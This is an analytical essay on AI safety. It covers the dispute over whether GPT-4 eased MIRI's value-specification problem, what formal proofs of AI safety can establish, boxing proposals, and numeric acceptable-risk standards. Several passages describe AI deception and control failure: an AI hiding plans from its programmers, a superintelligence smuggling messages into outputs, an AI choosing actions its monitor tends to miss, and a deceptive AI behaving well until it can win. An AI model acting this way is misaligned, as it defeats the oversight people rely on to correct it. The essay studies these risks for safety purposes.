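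If that is why MIRI stopped asking for proof, it dropped the requirement because nobody could meet it, which would normally count as lowering the standard. But people usually lower a standard to let something through, whereas MIRI became more opposed to going ahead and concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence for now. It is therefore hard to accuse MIRI of wishful thinking. The accusation would be more plausible against a company that dropped the same requirement and then released a model.

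### Did GPT-4 solve a problem that MIRI had called hard?

The comment thread belongs to Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which accuses MIRI of something like the opposite fault. Barnett later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and this post is a narrower and more careful version of the same complaint. He thinks that MIRI expected two separate problems to be hard:

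1. People have to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. They have to make an AI care about maximising that function.

He thought GPT-4 had made great progress on the first problem, since it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He didn't think that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the first problem was completely solved, and he didn't accuse MIRI of saying that a superintelligence wouldn't understand people. He distinguished an AI that understands values, but might lie about them or stay silent, from a function that people can consult. He concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

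He cited a good deal of text to support this. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard and answered with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong goal. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares retold the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. An article on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky explained alignment ideas, says the ideal would be a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. According to the article, such a function "probably solves the whole problem", because a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts. The article also says that as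 of 2017 every related formal proposal had failed immediately.

Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had confused what an AI can predict with what it prefers. He said that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting all of that into the AI's *preferences*, a point he also made in his later correction to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He compared GPT-4's good answers to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need ball bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful that it will work.

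Barnett replied, correctly, that he had expressly not accused MIRI of that mistake. As another reader understood the remaining dispute, Yudkowsky thinks that complex values are a small target, which nobody will hit by chance, while Barnett thinks that the target has become easy to describe, because a short piece of code can now "ask GPT what's good". Someone in the thread answered that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Rob Bensinger similarly argued that an AI could always have consulted a human, and asked which problem people had solved by letting it consult another AI.

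The question is fair, and the answer to it is partly convincing. A human on the phone is slower than a superintelligence and can't follow its reasoning, while a language model can be part of the system and judge every step. Although this doesn't make the larger system act on the model's judgments, it does make the function much more useful than phoning a human.

Soares had told Barnett that he remembered people arguing that an AI could of course work out what "value" meant by reading Wikipedia and looking at some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. The abstract of his 2016 paper supports this recollection, saying that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda illustrates the same point with evolution, which "intended" sex for reproduction, although people who understand this still use contraceptives.

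Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. The AI in the 2016 fable understands people well enough to speak English with its programmers, realise that they wouldn't like its plans, and hide those plans. Soares's "no easy task" was for a programmer to look inside an AI's mind, find the part that represents a human's preferences, and connect it to the AI's goals in a way that still works after the AI has changed its picture of the world, which GPT-4 doesn't do.

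But Bensinger also conceded that MIRI's term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing. MIRI chose the term in 2014 for whatever would remain of the alignment problem if people could already make an AI reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the universe. He called this remainder a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem. Elsewhere in the exchange he said that MIRI had never considered a function like Barnett's an important part of alignment, and Barnett immediately countered by quoting the Arbital article.

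### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter thought the two sides of the argument meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the other commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. GPT-4 can supply that, as can an ordinary person. MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, the result of long reflection and moral argument that nobody has yet carried out. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that examples labelled by humans can't fully convey a category like "good", because humans haven't imagined most of the borderline cases. The commenter thought finding values in this sense was far beyond GPT-4 and might be as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

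Barnett accepted this for the full Friendly AI of 2008, but pointed out that MIRI later advised people to start with something more modest, an AI that carries out a limited task under human direction. An AI that cures cancer needs to know not to kill the patients, but not what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection. According to Arbital, aiming for a task might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", but describing the task to the AI would still be hard. GPT-4 is quite good at understanding what people mean by a task and which side effects they would mind.

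This is the strongest part of Barnett's case. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) says that alignment doesn't require exact human values, and Barnett cites the passage. Anyone who accepts that standard can't use the easiest reply to Barnett, which is to dismiss GPT-4 for not knowing humanity's considered wishes. MIRI has to rely entirely on its other reply, that knowing about values doesn't make an AI act on them when it is powerful and under pressure.

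The 2013 transcript, which neither side seems to have used, helps settle how important MIRI thought value specification was. Steinhardt asked whether Friendly AI was mostly about getting the "meta-utility function" right, meaning the rule by which an AI works out what it should value. Yudkowsky expected that to be 10% of the work, with the other 90% being to build the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. His estimate roughly matches Bensinger's "smallish but nontrivial", and he gave it ten years before GPT-4, so it wasn't an attempt to explain GPT-4 away.

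The transcript supports Barnett's point that a tenth of an enormous problem can still be very hard. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence would learn most concepts easily, because bad predictions have consequences for the mind that makes them. He said moral concepts were different, because nothing forces a mind to distinguish a fulfilled life from a drug-induced imitation of one if it can predict both people's behaviour without doing so. He called learning such concepts "this very difficult, very deep problem", and said it had a great deal to do with why Friendly AI was hard.

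Steinhardt thought an AI would form the concepts anyway in order to predict people, but would have no reason to act on them. In 2013 Yudkowsky partly disagreed. He expected the AI to learn the category of things that humans agree with, which he said includes every way of fooling them. Ten years later he told Barnett something very similar to what Steinhardt had said.

His objection also applies to GPT-4. A model that learns from people's approval may give answers that people approve of, but these could differ from what is good once a much stronger AI searches for outcomes that score well. A commenter on Barnett's post raised this as the best argument against him. Yudkowsky had made the same argument to Steinhardt and Amodei before any chatbot could hold a sensible conversation about ethics, so MIRI and its defenders did not invent it after the fact.

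MIRI got the timing wrong. In the transcript, Yudkowsky expected commercial AI to stay "well below human levels of abstraction" until a sudden jump. He would have been very impressed by a program that worked out for itself what "slippery" means. In 2010 someone suggested to him that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he liked the line and said he would try to remember it. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. If machines understand people years before they can overpower them, developers can use that understanding in their safety work, though it is unclear how much it helps.

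Yudkowsky thought language models helped a little. He wrote in Barnett's comment thread that if they ended up at the centre of future AIs, people might find a way to make readable human sentences an essential part of how those AIs think. Another commenter considered this a substantial advantage, because people can follow the reasoning of a system that has to reason in text. Bensinger saw it as a promising research direction but didn't think it solved the problem.

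Both sides could use Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, the reason would be that AIs were easier to make transparent than he thought. It answers in advance the complaint that no evidence could change a pessimist's mind. It also suggests that Barnett chose the less telling fact about language models, because by Yudkowsky's test their good answers to moral questions matter less than whether their written reasoning reflects what they are actually doing. Vojta Kovarik, who took MIRI's side in the thread, offered a different test, saying he would become more optimistic if developers could make a language model that nobody could talk out of its safeguards, without separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.

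A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. His restatement hardly mentions MIRI. Around 2015, he wrote, many people who thought about AI safety expected developers to give an AI a goal, which it would then pursue literally to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant, so that fear was misplaced, at least for current systems. This version is easier to defend than the original post, but it is about a community's expectations rather than any published standard, and it doesn't cover the systems MIRI was worried about.

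One reader who reviewed the dispute was impatient with people who kept saying what Yudkowsky had really meant in 2008. The reader pointed out that someone who read the essays in 2024 has a better idea of what they say than someone who read them when they came out. Going by the texts, Barnett is right that MIRI called value specification hard and that progress on it came sooner than MIRI expected. The texts don't support the further charge that MIRI changed its standard when GPT-4 came close to meeting it. MIRI's researchers had said for years that an AI could understand its makers and still not do what they wanted, and in 2013 Yudkowsky had said that nine-tenths of the work lay outside value specification.

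## What a mathematical proof of safety could establish

MIRI still called proof necessary in 2013, but by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares were content to do without it. Whether they lowered their standard depends partly on how much safer a proof could have made a superintelligence. They gave up little if a proof could not have helped much, but they made a concession if it could have and they dropped the requirement because nobody knew how to prove anything useful about the AIs that developers were actually building.

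### Ten thousand rewrites

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted an AI's values to survive a billion rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 99.99% chance of leaving the values intact, they have only about a 37% chance of surviving even 10,000. To raise that to 99%, the risk per rewrite would have to fall to about one in a million. Testers would need roughly three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is that low, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites.

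Yudkowsky valued proof because it keeps the risk of failure from building up each time an AI rewrites itself. In the 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted, he wrote that the steps of a proof contain "no independent sources of failure". If the AI proves every rewrite correct in the same formal system, that system is consistent, and the proof checker works, then every rewrite is correct. If the system is inconsistent, all the rewrites are in doubt. The rewrites therefore share a single risk. If that risk is 1%, the chance of success is 99% whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or ten thousand.

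The argument assumes that an error introduced in one rewrite will persist through later ones. An AI whose values have shifted slightly will judge the next rewrite by its new values, so it has no reason to change them back. Errors need not build up if people can inspect and repair the AI between rewrites.

It also assumes a great many rewrites, whereas developers today mostly replace a model by training a successor. Over ten successors, 99.99% reliability at each step would give 99.9% overall, but nobody can show that a training run passes on a model's values anywhere near that reliably. Compounding therefore matters less than Yudkowsky expected in 2005, and the reliability of each step matters more.

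### How a proved system can still fail

Cryptographers learned early that a sound security proof can leave out important attacks. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number, meaning find the primes that multiply together to make it. People called such systems "provably secure", although, as MIRI's 2013 post explains, nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker tricked the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which Rabin's formal requirements did not cover. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a system's error messages or a computer's power use. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a team published a four-page security proof for a new kind of digital signature, and two years later another team easily broke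 the scheme.

The rowhammer attack exploits the physical behaviour of memory chips, which store data as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. A program that reads one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip a 0 to a 1. In 2015 Google researchers used this to take over a computer, using a program that had no permission to access the memory it changed. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the software wrote there. Rowhammer makes that assumption false, so the proof's conclusion can fail even though its logic is valid.

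Something similar can happen one layer up. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding large numbers of odd inputs to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The tests exposed a memory error in the software the program runs on, the runtime of the proof language Lean.

A proof that an AI is safe could therefore fail in three places: the specification, the model of the world, and the proof itself. The following figures, which are only illustrative, compare the three. The third row gives the chance that the AI breaks its specification even though the world model is right. For the proved AI, that can happen only if there is a mistake in the proof or its checker.

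| Possible fault | AI tested only | AI proved to meet its specification |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omits something that matters | 10% | 10% |
| The world model is wrong in a way that matters | 5% | 5% |
| The AI does not meet the specification | 30% | 0.1% |
| **Chance of at least one fault, at most** | **45%** | **15.1%** |

Adding the rows slightly overstates the risk because two faults can occur together, but the total is a valid upper limit even if the faults are related. In this example, the proof removes two-thirds of the doubt. Perfecting the proof would then lower the total by only another 0.1 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the specification would lower it by 5.

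With other numbers, the proof could matter much more or much less. Someone who thinks the specification is probably wrong will gain little from a proof. MIRI thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than the security or safety of a computer system, because specifying it takes a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. A hostile AI would also search for whatever the specification left out, so a small omission that might never matter in the specification for a bridge could be fatal in one for a superintelligence.

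### The researchers who kept the goal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro were still asking for proof after MIRI had stopped. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls it the only path to controllable AGI. Their approach relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. One well-known proof system has a checker only 300 lines long. Since even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, people could let an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program obeys the rules, and they would need to trust only the checker. Powerful chips would run only programs that came with such a proof.

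Tegmark and Omohundro think large neural networks are far too messy to verify easily. They propose using the networks to discover how to do a task, then having other AI tools extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Addition has an exact definition, but "don't drive humanity extinct" is harder to define. The 2023 paper leaves that definition for later and starts with easier requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

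Their argument that proof is the *only* path uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. This is sound as far as it goes, but a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system has a flaw. A proof also covers only the states that the axioms describe. If the axioms assumed that memory changes only when it is written to, the proof would not have ruled out Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows.

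The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others in a more cautious version. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask developers for three things:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form that others can audit.

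The verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than that harm is impossible. Ideally, society would decide together how much risk to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. "Guaranteed safe" AI is therefore an acceptable-risk argument with mathematics as its main evidence. Its supporters had already accepted some risk, but unlike most developers, they doubt that tests alone can show it is small, since users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

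They also don't require everything that Friendly AI was meant to include. The paper ranks safety specifications on a scale from none at all to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The top of the scale is close to the 2008 goal, but an AI system can meet the definition of guaranteed safe AI without reaching it.

The world model has to cover people, who are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could list everything a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and that the proof would then have to hold for every item on the list. For a self-driving car, the list might include a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but the longer the list, the fewer actions the AI can prove safe. If the car has to allow for everything a pedestrian could do, it may not be able to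 drive at all.

The proof stops errors from building up in the AI's reasoning, but errors in its world model can still build up. A footnote in the paper shows how this brings back Yudkowsky's old problem. If the world model has at most a small chance, ε, of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.01% and n is 10,000, that lower bound is again 37%.

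### What the critics got right

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked out directly which dangers they face. He likes formal methods and maintains a popular software testing tool, but he thinks that even a small modern network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to produce useful results.

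Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the first point that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people write them down where others can check them. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might predict the world very well with a model that no human can read, and people could hardly rely on such a model to check the AI.

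*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the limits of such proofs with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers formally verified that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would only have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be much harder to model than a landing. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years to prove that a new piece of DNA can't hurt anyone. In 2022, a leading team simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

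A reader correctly objected that nobody had asked for this, and that the actual proposal was a DNA-making machine that provably can't produce *certain* pathogens, a much narrower property. The narrower proof would be valuable, but it would cover only the listed pathogens, and a superintelligence might design a new one.

Dickson also says that supporters of guaranteed safety expect to prove failure rates of zero. This fairly describes some of what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, but not the 2024 paper, which accepts limits on the probability of failure. His more lasting objection is that a proof describes a particular machine, and users have no easy way to know that the machine or online chatbot they are using is the one that was proved safe.

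*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's worry that the relevance of a proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

### Dalrymple moves the proof from the AI to its products

David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, in 2023. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people use powerful AI without harm. He went on to run Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme to try the idea.

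According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme had been about to choose a team to develop AI that could use its proof tools, but in November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that ordinary AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He put the effort into broadening the tools themselves. The first demonstration he had in mind was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. AI was making proof easier, and he had less time than he had planned for; he had not concluded that proof was too hard.

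By mid-2026 he had left the programme. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that Safeguarded AI seeks proofs about what an AI produces, not a proof that the AI itself is safe. It treats the AI "kind of like uranium", dangerous but useful inside a well-built container. The AI works in isolation and produces something, such as a piece of software or a small single-purpose neural network, along with a proof that the product meets set criteria. People check the proof and take out only the product.

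A hostile superintelligence might hide a message or a weapon in a product that passes every check. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes asking it only questions that have exactly one right answer. Someone who wants a design for a face mask would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualifies. The AI must then prove that its design is that one, so it can only give the right answer or refuse, and can't hide anything in the design. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP.

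This is mostly not a retreat from proving the AI safe to proving something easier. Tegmark and Omohundro had already proposed in 2023 that untrusted AIs should supply proofs for their recommended actions, and the 2024 paper allowed developers to verify an AI's output instead of the AI. For tasks with a unique answer, the method also removes the need to know what the AI wants, which is more than most alignment research offers. The mask still depends on the specification and the science behind it, but engineers know a good deal about both. In response to the worry about new physics, Dalrymple says that scientists have tested their theories far beyond the energies and distances that matter to power grids or factories.

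He did give up the plan to have everyone use the method. From 2022 to 2025 he assumed that governments would agree to make every developer with enough computing power use AI safely. He now thinks that is politically impossible, largely because China has started a huge project to make advanced chips without Western equipment. He also says the research would already have to be ready to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed, and in 2022 he expected it to take five to ten years. So he now hopes that well-behaved AIs will use the tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition against rogue ones.

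His estimate of the danger fell over the same period. In the interview he puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, roughly in line with the 5–8% that Transformer reported for human extinction. He has long asked new models probing questions to see whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to like the answers. Proofs had little to do with his lower estimate. He thinks models absorb a rough sense of good and evil from human writing, and that the right training strengthens it. He admits that his evidence is "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence".

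If Dalrymple is right about the models, proof is less necessary than he used to think, which would be a reason to drop it even if it were easy. But he can't pass on his evidence, so other people can't check it. When his interviewer asked what people should do if they were really trying to make sure they survived, Dalrymple agreed that they should keep superintelligence in a box and let it answer only narrow questions that leave no room for tricks. He said the best safety case is not to build it. He still considers the stricter method safer. He set it aside because he thinks people won't wait for it, which makes this a concession by the tests described earlier.

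### Cheaper proofs in 2026

Formal proof used to take so much work that few people could realistically choose it. The standard example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again, so it hardly matters if the AI sometimes writes nonsense.

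In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million to run a five-year project with the same aim. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives figures of about six billion tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and $50 per million tokens, so the run would have cost around $300,000 at public prices.

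The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that 239 test programs built from these libraries will finish without crashing, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a modelled version of the computer and its operating system. That property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, so the number of libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years. The project still did far more verification than was feasible before.

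If people had given up on proof only because it took too much work, some of them should now be asking for it again, as they are for ordinary software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that AI has made formal verification mainstream, though he warns that verified systems can still have bugs. But no leading developer or government appears to have made a proof of safety a condition of releasing an AI system. The closest thing is a cryptographic method, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), that lets a company prove which model produced a given answer. This deals with part of Dickson's worry about the chatbot at the other end of the line, because it would let a user confirm that an answer came from the model somebody had examined. It can't show whether that model is safe.

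One explanation is that proof was never the main obstacle. "Doesn't crash" is easy to specify, and Anthropic and Theorem could take their specifications from existing tests, but no test suite captures everything people mean by "doesn't manipulate people". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part has become writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. Likewise, in the worked example above, once the third row is close to zero, the remaining doubt is in the first two.

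The other explanation is that the proofs people wanted still can't be produced. AI has made it much easier to prove things about ordinary code, in which every line has a definite meaning. But a trained network is billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and being able to prove things about compression software doesn't make it much easier to show what such a network will do. If this explanation is right, nothing in 2026 has yet tested whether developers would want a proof about an AI if they could have one.

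Both explanations are probably true, but only the second fits MIRI, which demanded proof in 2013 even though it knew that a proof could not guarantee safety. Dropping that demand was a concession, though a smaller one than it seems to people who think a proof would have guaranteed safety. The size of the concession depends on how much of the danger comes from AIs that violate a good specification rather than from specifications that were wrong to begin with. If most of the danger comes from AIs violating good specifications, developers gave up their best protection and have not yet shown that training and testing can replace it.

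## How strict an acceptable-risk standard is in numbers

Developers who can't prove that an AI is safe have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but people disagree widely about how small an acceptable risk is. In 2022 Yudkowsky said he would accept an almost 50% chance of a billion deaths. Stuart Russell wants developers to keep the chance of human extinction below about one in 100 million a year. These numbers measure different risks, so we can't compare the two standards by the size of the numbers alone.

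### Limits for factories, reactors and aircraft

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. The worst risks are unacceptable whatever their benefits, and the smallest need little further attention. People may tolerate a risk in the middle band for its benefits if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

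For years, American nuclear regulators judged reactors safe without specifying how much risk was acceptable. No method existed for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then developed numerical goals, as its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes. For aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a figure for catastrophic failures, meaning those that would kill more than one person and usually destroy the plane.

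| Event | Limit or goal | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a British worker from the job | 1 in 1,000 | per worker, per year |
| Death of a member of the British public from a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | per person, per year |
| Death from a risk that counts as "broadly acceptable" in Britain | 1 in a million | per person, per year |
| Accident at a major British industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | per site, per year |
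| Severe damage to the core of an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor, per year |
| Large release of radioactive material from an American reactor | 1 in a million | per reactor, per year |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | about 1 in a billion | per kind of failure, per flight hour |

Regulators use these figures only to guide their judgement. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and the NRC doesn't use its goals to license individual reactors. Most industries are also much safer than the limits require. British construction workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, below the 1 in 1,000 at which HSE would call it unacceptable.

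The aviation figure is a rate per hour, so the total risk it allows depends on how many hours a system runs. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour. An AI that ran day and night would run for 8,760 hours a year, so at the same rate its yearly chance of one particular kind of catastrophe would be about 1 in 114,000. If 100,000 copies ran at once, there would be nearly one such catastrophe a year on average.

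HSE's limits give very different results when applied to extinction. If an AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, each person's risk would also be 1 in 10,000, which is just within the limit for the public. HSE has another limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If that limit is extended so that an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely, an accident that kills all 8 billion people could have a chance of only about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter. HSE endorses neither calculation. It says that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial sites, and that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

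### Russell's ceiling

Russell argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Transformer quotes a stronger version, in which companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer".

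Russell repeated the figure of 1 in 100 million in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he wanted the risk from AI to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. The NRC similarly aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that a plant's neighbours already face.

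Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year is less cautious than it may look, because it still allows an average of 80 deaths a year, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to show that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

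The comparison with reactors is less reliable. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times higher than the figure Russell gives for a meltdown. A country with a hundred reactors that only just met the benchmark could expect a damaged core about once a century. If Russell had started from that benchmark and still required extinction to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, his limit on extinction risk would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. But that requirement is lenient toward developers, because extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown.

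### What experts think the risk is

In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, half of the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and none was below 5%. A steady risk of about 1 in 260 a year would add up to 25% by 2100. That annual risk is nearly 400,000 times Russell's looser ceiling and nearly four million times his stricter one, so "millions of times safer" is about right for someone who accepts both the median and the stricter ceiling. It is still roughly 400 to 4,000 times the ceilings derived from the NRC's benchmark, which are looser than Russell's.

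The comparison is rough because the question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and some respondents thought permanent disempowerment might not be so bad. The organisers had also invited people who were already worried, and one critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

Other well-known estimates are similar, though they don't all refer to the same event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. Whitworth reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 25% and Google's Sundar Pichai puts it at 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes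 the public alarm in September 2026, when millions of people learned that researchers give such estimates.

Forecasters outside this circle disagree far more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. One in a million by 2100 is about 1 in 80 million a year, which almost meets Russell's ceiling. A regulator who trusted the most optimistic forecasters could therefore adopt his ceiling and change very little.

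Russell admits that he can't say where the widely quoted percentages come from, apart from each person's best guess. He wants developers to have to show that the risk is low enough, and he told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Companies' own capability thresholds specify how capable an AI must be before stronger safeguards apply, not how much risk is acceptable. A government that set a number would also need an agreed way to measure the risk, and even the event can be hard to define. The NRC spent years trying to define the "large release" in its own goal and gave up in 1993.

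### How much testing a limit demands

The obvious way to measure a risk is to run the system many times and count the failures. If an AI fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can find the largest p that would still have given a clean record 5% of the time by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

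The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n. The testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below that.

To support a limit of one in a million, they therefore need three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in total if the AI fails once. Russell's ceiling would take 300 million clean trials, each lasting a year because the ceiling is a yearly limit.

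Aircraft makers can't show by testing alone that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion per flight hour either, because they would need three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Instead, they calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. The FAA doesn't normally let any single failure cause a catastrophe, so at least two things have to go wrong. If two independent parts each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testers can check each part with about 90,000 hours of running.

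The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes that could disable both parts, and warns that a calculation alone generally isn't enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. An AI developer might try the same approach by having a second AI monitor the first. If the first attempts something disastrous once in a million tasks, and the monitor misses one attempt in a thousand, the combined rate would appear to be one disaster in a billion tasks. But if the first AI had learned which actions the monitor tends to miss, it would choose those, and the real rate could be close to one in a million.

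Testers also have to assume that the AI will behave after its release as it did in the tests. In the essay on MIRI's website that sets the 50% bar, Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to make itself look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. Suppose developers think that a new AI has

- a 45% chance of being safe;
- a 45% chance of having an ordinary fault that appears once in 1,000 trials;
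- a 10% chance of being deceptive, so that it behaves perfectly until it can win.

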